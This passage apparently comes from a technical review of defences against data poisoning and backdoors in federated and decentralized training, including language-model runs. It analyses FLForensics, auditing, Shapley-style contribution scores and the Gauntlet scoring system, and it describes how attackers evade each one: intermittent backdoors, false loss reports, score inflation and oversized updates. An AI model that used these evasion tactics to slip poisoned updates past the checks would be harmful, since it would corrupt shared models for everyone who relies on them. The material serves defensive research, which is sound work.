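The sum runs over the checkpoints t in which the participant took part. Here g(i, t) is the participant's update, α(t) is the server's learning rate, and ∇L(target, t) is the gradient of the loss on the misclassified input. The sum resembles TracIn but uses a whole update in place of one example's gradient. The server computes the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wanted, so an update that lowers this loss makes the misclassification more likely. The minus sign gives such an update a positive score, so a positive score still indicates a harmful update.

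The earlier three-parameter example shows why the score can detect a backdoor when the target is known. The backdoored node had the training gradient (0.8, 0.6, 5), but the third parameter did not affect its score on clean test data. Suppose that, on an input with the trigger, the gradient of the loss for the attacker's label is (0, 0, 0.4), and that the server's learning rate is 1. With a local learning rate of 0.1, the backdoored node's update is (−0.08, −0.06, −0.5). The dot product of this update and the gradient is −0.2, so the node's score is +0.2. The other three senders never changed the third parameter, so they score zero. If the attacker spreads the backdoor over ten rounds, it scores 0.02 in each, and the total is still 0.2 if the server has stored all ten.

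### A second score for unusual honest data

Real updates are rarely so easy to separate. For example, if the attacker's label is "cat", an honest participant with many cat pictures can also get a high score, because their updates make the model more likely to predict "cat", even on the target.

Jia and colleagues solve this with a second score, which uses the same formula and label but a different input, such as an image of random noise. A participant with many cat images also makes the model more likely to classify the noise as a cat. A malicious participant mainly affects inputs with the trigger, so its second score should be low.

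The server then groups participants with similar pairs of scores, using a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It suspects every group whose average target score is positive and calculates the ratio of the second score to the target score. The cut-off is the same ratio calculated for all suspects together, and the server flags the groups at or below it. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

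| Group | Participants | Average target score | Average second score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Honest, many cats | 10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Honest, few cats | 70 | −0.05 | −0.06 | not suspected |

Across all 30 suspects, the second scores add up to 2.2 and the target scores to 5.5, so the cut-off is 2.2/5.5 = 0.4. The server flags the malicious group and clears the honest one.

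However, this cut-off is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one suspected group always lies at or below it. The server could therefore accuse honest participants even if the misclassification were an ordinary mistake. When Jia and colleagues used a trigger so small that the attack had almost no effect, the method missed all 20 malicious participants and flagged 10 of the 80 honest ones.

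They therefore propose first checking whether the input is a target. If the ratio of every suspected group lies between 0.2 and 5, the server treats the input as an ordinary mistake. In the example, the malicious group's ratio of 0.1 falls outside this range. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 target inputs and 49 of 50 others.

### What the theorems assume

Jia and colleagues proved that a malicious participant's target score is at least as high as that of an honest participant with few examples of the attacker's label. They also proved that the second score minus the target score is never larger for a malicious participant than for an honest one. The proofs assume that every participant takes part in every checkpoint, that the second input is a genuine example of the label, and that the loss changes linearly over one update.

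The theorems follow largely from how an attack is defined. At every checkpoint, a malicious update must reduce the loss on the target at least as much as any honest update, and must reduce the loss on the second input no more than an honest one does. With a linear loss, these conditions determine the order of the scores in each round, and adding up the rounds gives the theorems. A participant that attacks only occasionally doesn't meet the definition. The theorems also allow equal scores, so they don't guarantee a gap that clustering could find.

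The step from differences to ratios needs a condition that the paper does not state. If a malicious participant has a target score of 4 and a second score of −1, and an honest one has scores of 1 and −0.5, the scores satisfy the theorems. But the malicious participant's ratio is −0.25, which is higher than the honest one's −0.5. The claimed order of the ratios is certain only if the honest participant's second score is not negative.

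### Detection results and storage

The experiments covered three attacks on five datasets, four of images and one of tweets. Most runs had 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics classified every participant correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In the other four, it wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest participants and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. Jia and colleagues picked one misclassified target at random for each dataset, so the experiments did not measure how much the result depends on which input is used.

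In the default attack on CIFAR-10, a version that used only the target score wrongly flagged 10 of 80 honest participants (12.5%). The version that used both scores made no errors. This supports the explanation that the false alarms come from honest participants with many examples of the attacker's label.

Unlike the attacks on ARGUS, the default attack was almost invisible in ordinary accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 83.7% to 83.1%, while the attack success rate was 68.2%. Defences during training did not reliably help:

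- Four robust rules for combining updates left the success rate on CIFAR-10 between 64% and 95%. On handwritten digits, the same rules reduced it to about 1%.
- FLDetector, which looks for participants whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, classified 96% of participants correctly on handwritten digits but only 40% on CIFAR-10. For one of the other attacks, it got every participant wrong on three datasets.

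FLForensics became less reliable when malicious participants attacked only in some rounds. When they attacked with a probability of 50% per round, the backdoor worked 54.5% of the time and FLForensics missed 10% of the malicious participants. When that probability was 20%, the backdoor worked 20% of the time and FLForensics missed 35% of them. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the method only by making the attack less effective. The results support this trade-off, but a backdoor that works 20% of the time can still do serious harm.

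Storage grows with the size of the model, the number of participants and the number of checkpoints. For CIFAR-10, the server stored 150 checkpoints, which took only 15.22 GB because the network was small. The same number of updates for a billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take about 30 terabytes. Fewer checkpoints may be enough. With 50, the method still made no errors in the default attack, but with 10 it wrongly flagged three honest participants. The stored updates are also a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training.

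### Why it helps more after an attack

The target score requires an input that an evaluator usually doesn't have during training. Someone first has to notice that the model misclassifies this input, and by then the model is in use. The server must also have started storing updates before anyone knew of an attack.

If the server finds malicious participants after training, it can still exclude them and train again. Jia and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in a case where FLForensics had missed 2 of the 20 malicious participants. The attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, and accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.8%. FLForensics cannot trace attacks that simply lower accuracy on all inputs, because they have no target input to compare with ordinary inputs. A score based on ordinary test data is better suited to those attacks.

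### Testing models with private inputs

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, tried to find backdoors in decentralized learning before they do harm. Selected nodes audit their neighbours' models with inputs that they keep secret, so that an attacker can't prepare for them. The auditors look for three signs:

- Unusual certainty. A model that receives random noise should have no reason to prefer one class. A backdoored model may strongly favour the attacker's class.
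- Unstable predictions. An attacker can train its model to appear uncertain about noise. Pan and Tang argue that this makes its predictions change abruptly, so auditors add small disturbances to the model's internal values and measure how much its output changes.
- Extreme activations. A hidden trigger needs a few internal units that react very strongly. Auditors therefore check whether some units have values far from the rest, even on clean inputs.

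To measure certainty, auditors multiply the highest class probability by one minus the normalized entropy. Normalized entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five classes, a model that gives each a probability of 20% scores 0 for certainty. If it gives one class 90% and the others 2.5% each, it scores 0.64. But an honest node whose data is mostly from one class may also favour that class when given noise. Pan and Tang acknowledge that differences in data can make this measure less reliable.

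For each of the three signs, the auditor measures a neighbour's distance from the median of all the neighbours it has audited and divides it by the typical distance. It adds the three results to get z, gives the neighbour a reward of e⁻ᶻ and uses the reward to update a running trust score that starts at 0.5. Even ordinary neighbours can get low rewards, because half of the audited neighbours are, by definition, at least one typical distance from the median on any one sign. A neighbour at exactly that distance on all three gets a reward of e⁻³, or 0.05, so its trust falls over time. The trust limit therefore has to be low enough not to exclude such neighbours.

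Auditors also check neighbours they have not examined for a while, so a node with low trust can regain it. The other nodes don't audit anyone. They give most of their weight to neighbours that do, so they depend on those auditors being honest and choosing well. Pan and Tang place the auditors at well-connected points so that, ideally, every other node is linked to one.

The experiments used 20 nodes, only four of which were auditors. Fewer than half of any auditor's neighbours were malicious. In one task, the nodes trained a language model to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five categories. Pan and Tang compared their method with four defences, including Multi-Krum, each of which ran on all honest nodes. They describe auditing as "highly competitive" with these defences at limiting backdoors while preserving accuracy. This is weaker than claiming that auditing outperformed them,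 although it needed far fewer defending nodes. The claim is also about the trained models, not how many honest neighbours the auditors distrusted.

Pan and Tang also found that as their calculated measure of the backdoor's spread increased, the attack success rate rose gradually in transformers, the type of model behind most language models. In convolutional networks, which are common for images, it jumped abruptly, so a low success rate early in training is weak evidence that the attack will fail.

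### Comparing the three methods

| | ARGUS | FLForensics | Active auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it works | during training | after someone has found a misclassified target | during training |
| What the defender must know | the general form of the trigger and the network up to two links away | one target input, its wrong label and stored updates | which random inputs suit the type of data |
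| Who must cooperate | the sender's other honest neighbours | a server that receives all updates | honest auditors, and nodes that rely on them |
| Does it use an influence score? | no | yes | no |

ARGUS and FLForensics could complement each other. If several neighbours agree on a trigger, a node could add it to its own images and measure influence on those images, without waiting for the backdoor to cause harm. Neither paper tests this combination. In a network without a server, the node would still have to distinguish the effect of a neighbour's own training from the effect of what it had received from others.

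## Contribution scores computed by a server, and how easily they shift

In federated learning, the server receives all the updates from a round, so it can average any group of them and measure the resulting model's test loss without any retraining. In decentralized learning, a node can do this only with its neighbours' models.

Researchers call the resulting numbers contribution scores and developed them mainly to divide rewards, for instance among drug companies that train a model together. The scores can also be used to identify suspects, who are participants repeatedly scored as harmful.

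### Testing every group

Suppose the model has one parameter, which starts the round at 0 and has a best value of 1.0. The test loss is the squared distance from 1.0. Participant P sends an update of +0.8, Q sends +0.6 and R, which is harmful, sends −0.8. The server can form eight groups, including the empty one:

| Group | Parameter after averaging | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 1.00 |
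| P | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| R | −0.8 | 3.24 |
| P and Q | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| P and R | 0 | 1.00 |
| Q and R | −0.1 | 1.21 |
| P, Q and R | 0.2 | 0.64 |

The Shapley value averages a participant's effect over all orders in which the three can join. R joins first in two of the six orders and raises the loss by 2.24 each time. It raises the loss by 0.96 when it joins after only P, by 1.05 when it joins after only Q, and by 0.55 in each of the two orders where it joins last. The average is (2 × 2.24 + 0.96 + 1.05 + 2 × 0.55) / 6 = +1.265. The same calculation gives −0.895 for P and −0.730 for Q. The three values add up to −0.36, the total change in loss from 1.00 to 0.64 when all three join.

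R stands out clearly, and leaving it out would reduce the loss from 0.64 to 0.09. But 10 participants form 1,024 groups, 20 form more than a million, and 100 form about 10³⁰. In the original version of the calculation, the server would have to train a separate model for each group.

To approximate the scores with less work, the server can reuse the updates from a single training run, as in the example, and add up the scores over the rounds. It can also sample random orders of participants, which reduces the number of evaluations for n participants from the order of 2ⁿ to n log² n, according to *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (Kuznetsov and Wang, 2026). *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) examines GTG-Shapley, which also skips rounds in which the model barely improved and places each participant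 equally often near the start of the sampled orders.

### Zeno and the choice of how many to drop

A server can avoid groups altogether by testing each update alone. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed an early method of this kind. For an update u, a current model x and a learning rate γ, the score is

loss(x) − loss(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

The first two terms measure how much the update lowers the loss on a small test sample. The last term penalizes large updates, with ρ setting the strength of the penalty. A high score is good here, unlike in the convention used so far. The server ranks the updates, drops the b lowest and averages the rest. It draws the test sample only after the updates have arrived, so participants cannot tailor their updates to it.

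In the example, with a learning rate of 1 and ρ = 0.1, P scores 0.90, Q 0.80 and R −2.30. If b is 1, the server drops R. If R had honestly sent +0.7, it would have scored 0.86 and the server would have dropped Q instead. Zeno ranks updates only within a round, partly because Xie and colleagues expect such false positives and partly because different participants may be faulty in different rounds.

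Dropping honest updates did little damage in a test without attackers. Twenty participants trained on similar CIFAR-10 images. Each round, the server scored their updates on only four images and dropped four updates. The model learned as fast as it did with plain averaging.

Zeno needs only one honest participant, whereas most earlier defences needed an honest majority. But the server has to choose b without knowing the number of attackers q. In the guarantee that Xie and colleagues proved for m participants with similar data, the part of the error that remains however long training lasts is proportional to

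(b − q + 1)(m − q) / (m − b)²

With 20 participants and 8 attackers, this is 0.08 if the server drops 8 updates and 0.94 if it drops 12. If it drops fewer than 8, the guarantee doesn't apply.

The method also depends on the server's test data. When participants have different data, the guarantee assumes that the test data represent every participant's data, and Xie and colleagues give the example of a server that holds the entire training set. This is realistic if the server hands out the data itself, as in volunteer computing, but not if hospitals join because they can't share their records.

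### Trajectory Shapley values

Kuznetsov and Wang use a smaller test set of 500 images, and they measure distance from a reference update instead of loss. In each round, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It trains the current model on its own images for as many steps as the participants take. The resulting change is the reference update.
2. It averages the updates of a group and measures the distance between this average and the reference.
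3. It converts the distance into a utility between 0 and 1, which is 1 / (1 + distance² / squared length of the reference).
4. It estimates each participant's Shapley value from these utilities and adds it to the participant's total from earlier rounds.
5. It uses the total as the participant's weight in the average, or zero if the total is negative.

If the reference update in the example is +1.0, the empty group has a utility of 0.50, P alone has 0.96 and R alone has 0.24. Because the utility always stays between 0 and 1, a single enormous update cannot dominate the totals.

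The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 100 participants, ten of which took part in each of 500 rounds. Malicious participants shifted all their labels by a fixed pattern. One setting had 20 malicious participants, 50 honest ones with similar data and 30 whose data differed strongly. The other had 50, 25 and 25, respectively. The server sampled 20 orders per round, so it evaluated at most about 160 of the 1,024 possible groups.

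Kuznetsov and Wang compared their method with plain averaging, leave-one-out scores and CGSV, which scores participants by how well their updates agree in direction with the average update. Their method reached the highest accuracy in both settings. When 20 participants were malicious, it gave all 20 a final weight of zero. CGSV gave its highest weight to a malicious participant and almost none to many honest ones.

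However, many of the 30 honest participants with unusual data also ended with a weight of zero. Kuznetsov and Wang show the weights only in a plot, but if half of those 30 had a weight of zero, a server that treated zero as proof of malice would wrongly accuse 15 of the 80 honest participants, or 19%. Leave-one-out scores instead left most of the malicious participants with small positive weights, but gave appreciable weights to most honest participants, including those with unusual data.

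The utility itself may explain part of this. An update as long as the reference brings the model closer to the reference only if the angle between them is below 60 degrees, but a small step lowers the loss at any angle below 90 degrees. An honest update at 75 degrees is therefore mildly useful, yet it scores as harmful when the server tests it alone. Adding up the scores from the 50 or so rounds each participant joined doesn't remove this error.

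### Secure-CHG and the early rounds

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, designed a score for servers that have no test data. They focused on attacks late in training, when all updates become small. They argue that malicious updates then become indistinguishable from honest ones in size and direction. Small size alone wouldn't cause this, because a server can divide each update by its length and compare the directions. They also assume that late honest updates are mostly random noise around zero and that attackers imitate this noise.

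To separate the two groups again, each participant reports its training loss along with its update. A participant that trains on wrong labels should keep a high loss, because its labels conflict with what the model has learned. The server multiplies the gradient of the model's last layer by this loss. It then calculates Shapley values, measuring the utility of a set of participants by how close the set's average is to the average of all participants. Che and colleagues derived a formula that gives the Shapley values for this utility directly, so the server doesn't have to evaluate each set.

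In early rounds, the server applies two filters before it uses the score. The first removes updates that point against the average, and the second removes roughly the lowest quarter of the remaining participants, ranked by their last-layer gradients. Once the loss stops falling quickly, the server uses only the score.

The main test used CIFAR-10 and ten participants, two of whom labelled dogs as cats. Che and colleagues don't say how they divided the images among participants. The table gives averages over rounds 21 to 50, in percent.

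| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the attacked class | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 19.5 | 60.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 42.0 | 27.6 | 61.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 37.8 | 31.3 | 62.4 |
| Median | 34.8 | 28.0 | 60.5 |
| Filters only | 33.1 | 35.8 | 61.3 |
| Contribution score only | 67.3 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| Krum with contribution score | 20.8 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Secure-CHG | 18.8 | 49.9 | 60.5 |

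The contribution score worked only in combination with a filter. On its own, it made the attack more successful than no defence did. Che and colleagues explain that the malicious participants gained high scores in the first rounds and kept their influence. The score's use of the reported loss may have contributed. If eight honest participants have a loss of 0.1, two malicious ones have a loss of 1.0 and all gradients are equally long, the malicious pair supplies 71% of the total length that goes into the reference average, so the score partly measures agreement with the attackers.

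The filters can also remove honest participants. With ten participants, they remove at least three in every early round, so when only two are malicious, they remove at least one honest participant. Che and colleagues report no detection or false positive rates.

Secure-CHG also had the lowest attack success rate on a dataset of steel defects, at 24.9% compared with 40.8% without a defence. The simple median allowed a higher rate, 31.5%, but had better overall accuracy. On medical images, the attack barely worked even without a defence. In a separate backdoor test, Secure-CHG reduced the success rate from 23.4% to 9.4%, while the best rival reduced it to 20.3%. According to the paper's abstract, Secure-CHG reduces backdoor success 2.3-fold relative to Krum, but the backdoor test did not include Krum. The figure roughly matches the label-flipping test in the table, where the attack success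 rate with Multi-Krum was 2.2 times the rate with Secure-CHG.

The method has two weaknesses for detection. An honest participant with difficult data also has a high loss, which Che and colleagues name as a problem for future work. The server also cannot check the loss a participant reports, so a malicious participant can report a lower number.

### Watching reported losses

*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) relies entirely on reported losses. The server measures the relative change in each participant's loss from one round to the next. It flags a participant if the loss jumps, or if it hardly moves while still high, which could be a sign of a free-rider. The server then lowers the participant's weight for a fixed number of rounds and restores full weight if there are no further warning signs.

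The test used handwritten digits, five participants with different data, and 20 rounds. One participant reported false losses. Final accuracy was 84% with the defence and 41% with plain averaging. Bhaskar and colleagues give no detection rate.

The comparison is hard to interpret because plain averaging doesn't use the reported losses. A participant that trains honestly and lies only about its loss cannot affect the model, so something else must have reduced accuracy to 41%. The paper describes the attack as altered loss reports and doesn't explain the drop.

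The test also covers only dishonest participants whose reports look strange. A participant could send a harmful update and report losses of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 in successive rounds, and the server would see ordinary progress. Zeno and trajectory Shapley values avoid this weakness because the server takes its own measurements. Monitoring reported losses is useful mainly for detecting faults, such as a broken data pipeline whose owner has no reason to hide it.

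### When only the aggregation rule changes

Pejo and colleagues tested whether contribution scores change when the server combines the same kind of updates by a different rule. They used only five participants, because most scores approach zero when many take part. They compared GTG-Shapley with a cosine score, which measures how well a participant's update agrees with the combined update over time. The five scores add up to 1, so the average is 0.2, and higher scores are better.

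In one experiment, the five participants had similar CIFAR-10 images but increasingly wrong labels, from all correct for participant 1 to completely random for participant 5. The table gives the scores of participants 1 and 5, averaged over ten runs.

| Aggregation rule | Cosine score, correct labels | Cosine score, random labels | GTG-Shapley, correct labels | GTG-Shapley, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
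| Plain averaging | 0.215 | 0.173 | 0.203 | 0.189 |
| Krum | 0.188 | 0.212 | 0.194 | 0.203 |
| Zeno | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.187 | 0.187 |

Under plain averaging and Zeno, the cosine score ranked the two participants correctly. Under Krum, it ranked the participant with random labels above the one with correct labels. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum, which selects a single update, could not reliably select a good one when almost every participant had some wrong labels. The cosine score is then higher for participants whose updates are closer in direction to the one Krum selected.

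GTG-Shapley didn't reliably distinguish the two under any rule. Its scores varied between runs by 0.025 to 0.1, more than the differences in the table. It also failed in a test with four honest participants and one that flipped its labels. Under plain averaging, the attacker scored 0.192, nearly the same as an honest participant's 0.191. Under Zeno, the attacker had the highest average score, 0.210, though its lead was also within the variation between runs. The cosine score ranked the attacker last under all three rules.

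A robust rule can make an attacker look less harmful because it limits the effect of the attacker's update. In the example with P, Q and R, suppose the server takes the median of the updates instead of the average. The median of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8 is 0.6, so the loss is 0.16 instead of 0.64. R's leave-one-out score falls from +0.55 to +0.07, although R sent the same update. P's score improves from −0.57 to −1.05. When a server combines a robust rule with a contribution score, its designers therefore have to decide whether the score should measure the harm an update did under the rule or the harm it would have done without it.

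When participants each held between 6% and 51% of the data, the cosine scores mostly followed these shares, and the participant with 51% scored 0.556. Switching to FedProx or FedNova, two rules for participants with different data or computing power, changed the scores by at most 0.001. Pejo and colleagues list an average difference of 0.17 for this case, which doesn't fit the scores they report.

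The ranking also depends on what the server measures. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) scored participants by their effect on four properties of the model: accuracy, equal treatment of groups, tolerance to random noise and resistance to deliberately altered inputs. The four rankings were largely unrelated, and participants who improved accuracy sometimes worsened another property. A good accuracy score is therefore weak evidence that a participant is harmless.

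### Raising one's own score or lowering a rival's

Participants rewarded according to their scores have a reason to manipulate those scores. In *ACE*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed that participants with poor data can obtain high scores from five evaluation methods without reducing the model's accuracy, and that six countermeasures did not adequately prevent this.

Pejo and colleagues studied what a participant could achieve if it saw the other participants' updates before sending its own and had access to the server's test data. They describe this as a hypothetical worst case, though it could occur if the participant also runs the server or intercepts the traffic.

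In the first attack, the participant chose the update that gave it the best possible score. The attack ran over several rounds on a table of census records split among five participants. It raised the participant's leave-one-out score about 21-fold when all five had similar data and 39-fold when their data differed. These increases are so large partly because honest leave-one-out scores were close to zero. The participant's GTG-Shapley score rose by 236% and 39%, respectively, in the same two cases.

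The three-participant example shows that the attack doesn't have to harm the model. Suppose R is honest and sends +0.7. The model ends at 0.7 with or without R, so R's leave-one-out score is 0. If R knew the other updates and the test data, it could send +1.6 instead, without any training data of its own, and move the model to the best value of 1.0. R would then have the best score of the three, at −0.09, while P would score −0.01 and Q −0.04.

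Pejo and colleagues question whether this is malicious, since the update improves the model by the agreed measure. That depends on whether the improvement carries over to new data, because a participant that fits its update to the test examples may improve the loss on those examples more than on others. The attack needed the complete test set, and the researchers ran it only on the small census dataset because of memory limits.

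The other attack aimed to lower a rival's score. It worked with only 1 to 3% of the test data. When all participants had similar census records, the rival's score changed by about 5% or less, and most of the changes were not statistically significant. When their data differed, the rival's leave-one-out score fell by 263% over several rounds. A fall of more than 100% turns a positive score negative, so an honest participant can appear harmful. Rivals with unusual data, who already face the highest risk of false accusations, are easier to target because an attacker can affect them without affecting everyone else.

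This attack is easier to notice than the first. The attacker's own score fell more than the rival's in every case, and the model's loss rose sharply when the attack continued over many rounds. A server that monitors the overall loss would detect a problem, and the lowest score might even identify the attacker. Pejo and colleagues did not test whether robust aggregation rules stop either attack. They expect such rules to miss the first attack, because the rules target harmful updates and that attack's update appears helpful.

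### Scoring updates the server cannot see

Many federated systems prevent the server from reading individual updates, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from them. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum to the server. In a simple version, participants mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. P and Q agree on 5, which P adds to its update and Q subtracts. Q and R do the same with 3. The server receives 5.8, −1.4 and −3.8 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. The sum is 0.6 in both cases, so the average is still 0.2, but the masked values no longer reveal that R sent the harmful update.

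Zeno, trajectory Shapley values and FLForensics cannot work under these conditions. FedGT gets around the problem by revealing the sums of certain smaller groups, but this gives participants less privacy.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the updates fully hidden and has the participants measure contributions themselves. Each participant knows its own update and the model before and after the round. It can therefore add its update to the old model or subtract it from the new one, and measure the resulting model's loss on test data that the server has given to everyone.

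The Fair-Private score averages these two effects, then rescales the results to add up to the total improvement. In the example, R's share of the average is −0.8 / 3 ≈ −0.27. Adding this share to the old model raises the loss by 0.60, and including it in the new model raises the loss by 0.36. The average is +0.48, compared with −0.48 for P and −0.36 for Q. If the loss is quadratic, as it is here, and each update keeps its fixed share of the average, the average of the two effects is exactly the Shapley value. This may help explain why two measurements can replace testing so many groups.

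With nine participants on four image datasets, the rankings had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.94 with those from a Shapley calculation that used all updates, compared with only 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out scores. But every participant measures and reports its own score, so a dishonest one can report any value.

The second score, Everybody-Else, prevents this by leaving a participant's own report out of its score. Each participant reports how much all the others together improved the model. With three participants, P, Q and R, R's score combines P's report about Q and R with Q's report about P and R. Since only R is in both groups, the result mainly reflects R. Everybody-Else ranked participants about as accurately as Fair-Private.

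Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested detection with nine participants, one of which flipped its labels while the others had similar, correct data. They counted how often each score ranked the attacker lowest in ten runs. Both new scores did so more often than leave-one-out and cosine scores, and almost as often as the Shapley calculation with all updates. The results appear only in a plot, and the test included no honest participant with unusual data. The results also differ from those of Pejo and colleagues, who found that the cosine score could single out a label flipper but GTG-Shapley could not. GTG-Shapley's shortcuts may be part of the reason, but neither paper resolves the difference.

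Everybody-Else also makes participants look more alike. Before rescaling, the gap between two participants' scores is the Fair-Private gap divided by (N − 1)², where N is the total number of participants. With three participants, the gaps shrink to a quarter, so the scores in the example are −0.21 for P, −0.18 for Q and only +0.03 for R. With nine participants, they shrink to 1/64. Suppose eight of them each lower the loss by 0.1375 and the ninth raises it by 0.1, for a total improvement of 1.0. The eight each score −0.112 and the ninth scores −0.108, so it appears almost as helpful as the rest. A server can use the scores to rank participants, but it can't rely on a threshold of zero to identify harmful ones. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept a related drawback, which is that a participant who contributes nothing still gets a positive reward.

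A participant can also improve its rank without changing its own score. In the case with nine participants, the ninth should report that the others lowered the loss by 1.1. If it reported 0.8 instead, the others' scores would all drop a little and the ninth would move from last place to first. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants can lower others' scores this way, and suggest that the server look for unusual reports or use their median instead of their sum.

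Their analysis of manipulation assumes that participants train honestly and lie only about scores. A malicious participant could also send a harmful update and then file a false report about it. The attacks by Pejo and colleagues required both the test data and the individual updates of honest participants. Secure aggregation hides those updates, but potential attackers still get the test data because it is shared with everyone.

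## Loss-based scoring in live open training runs

In simulations, researchers choose which participants are malicious, so they can check whether a score identified them. A live, open run is a harder test because its participants are strangers who earn money from their scores. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Templar AI trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token. Anyone with an internet connection could take part without approval. A scoring system called Gauntlet determined whose updates were used and how much each participant earned.

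Every participant holds a complete copy of the model. In each round, it computes an update and uploads it to cloud storage that all the others can read. A validator scores the updates and decides which ones count by publishing a list of the best participants. Everyone then downloads their updates, averages them and applies the result, so all copies of the model stay the same without a server combining the updates.

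### The loss before and after one update

To score an update g, the validator applies it to the shared model θ and measures the change in loss on a random sample D of the training text:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βg, D)

β is the length of the step, and a positive score means that the update lowered the loss. For a small step, the score is approximately β ∇L(D) · g. If g is a plain training gradient, this is the product that TracIn sums. It is also the one-hop DICE score with the opposite sign and without the mixing weight. Like Zeno, the validator measures the actual change in loss instead of this approximation.

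The step has to be short because a single update contains more noise than an average of many. If a step of length β changes the loss by −β + 8β², the same update gets a LossScore of +0.03 at β = 0.05 and −0.03 at β = 0.15. Lidin and colleagues found that long steps led to more negative scores and inconsistent rankings. They recommend a β below the learning rate, although their published algorithm uses the full learning rate.

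At the end of a round, participants apply only the sign of the averaged update, so every parameter moves up or down by the learning rate. The validator also takes the sign when it scores a single update. The table shows the effect on the four senders from the earlier example, with a test gradient of (1, 0.5, 0) and a β of 0.01.

| Sender | Update | Sign of the update | LossScore (positive = helpful) |
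|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary data | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | +0.015 |
| Honest, unusual data | (−0.2, 0.3, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | −0.005 |
| Flipped labels | (−0.6, −0.2, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) | −0.015 |
| Backdoor | (0.8, 0.6, 5) | (1, 1, 1) | +0.015 |

The backdoor still scores as well as the ordinary honest update. Taking the sign also hides the backdoor's unusual size, since multiplying a whole update by 1,000 doesn't change its score. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often get poor LossScores, but when the sign is taken, this can only apply to updates whose parts are the wrong size relative to each other.

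All participants in this run drew their text from the same collection of educational web pages, so no honest participant should have unusual data. This removes a major cause of false accusations.

### Rankings over time

A participant's LossScore can vary widely between consecutive rounds even when its behavior doesn't change. The validator had time to evaluate only five participants per round, so comparing raw scores from different rounds would partly reward luck. Lidin and colleagues found rankings within a round more reliable, since participants that processed more data tended to rank higher. The validator therefore ranked the five participants by LossScore and used the ranking to update each one's long-term rating with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

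Ranks don't show how much harm an update does. An update that raises the loss by 0.01 and one that raises it by 10 have the same effect on the rating if both rank last. The rating can also be out of date. If 50 participants were active, each would have a one in ten chance of being evaluated in any round. A participant that earned a high rating honestly and then switched to harmful updates would have a 35% chance of going ten rounds without a new LossScore.

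### Copying, idleness and lost synchronization

Everyone can read the uploaded updates, so a free-rider could copy a good one and post it before the round ends. One party could also register several accounts and upload the same update from each. To discourage both, the system assigns each participant its own portion of the data in every round. The validator computes the LossScore on both this portion and random data. A participant that trained on its portion should usually lower the loss more on that portion than on the random data.

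The validator records +1 if the improvement is larger on the assigned data and −1 if it is larger on the random data. It keeps a running average μ of these results:

new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × latest result

If an honest participant gets +1 in 80% of its evaluations and −1 in the rest, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier is about equally likely to get +1 or −1, so its μ stays near zero. Lidin and colleagues don't give the value of γ, but at 0.9 a copier's μ would typically be about 0.23 away from zero. A participant's final score is μ times its OpenSkill rating. With a rating of 20, the honest participant would get 12, while a copier with a μ of 0.2 would get 4.

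This check tests whether a participant used its assigned data, which attackers can do too. A participant that trained on its portion and added examples with a backdoor trigger would probably pass. A free-rider might also pass by copying an update and adding a little training of its own. And a party with two accounts could train one update on both accounts' portions and submit it from each, so the average would count the same update twice.

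The validator runs checks that need less computation on a larger group, which always includes the participants currently on the list. It checks whether each update arrived on time and in the right format. Participants also send two values from each of the model's parameter tensors, the blocks that store its parameters. The validator averages the differences from its own values and divides by the learning rate. Because every parameter moves by one learning rate per round, the result roughly estimates how many rounds a participant's model has fallen behind. The estimate can be too low if upward and downward moves cancel out.

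A participant fails if this number exceeds 3. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24% of its former value. The published formula is flawed because the penalty improves a negative μ by raising it toward zero, for example from −0.4 to −0.3.

To calculate the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest final score from all the others and squares the differences. Squaring is meant to make one strong account more profitable than several weak ones. If the difference between a score and the minimum grew in proportion to computing power, a party with ten GPUs would receive ten times as much from one account (10² = 100) as from ten separate accounts (10 × 1² = 10). The lowest-scoring participant always receives nothing, even if its update was useful.

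### What one extreme update can do

Lidin and colleagues concede that some malicious behaviour may escape detection. They also warn that a participant can send one extremely large update before the validator lowers that participant's score, and that including the update even once could disrupt the average. Taking the sign of the average afterwards does not solve this, because if 14 updates have length 1 and another has length 1,000, the large one determines almost every sign.

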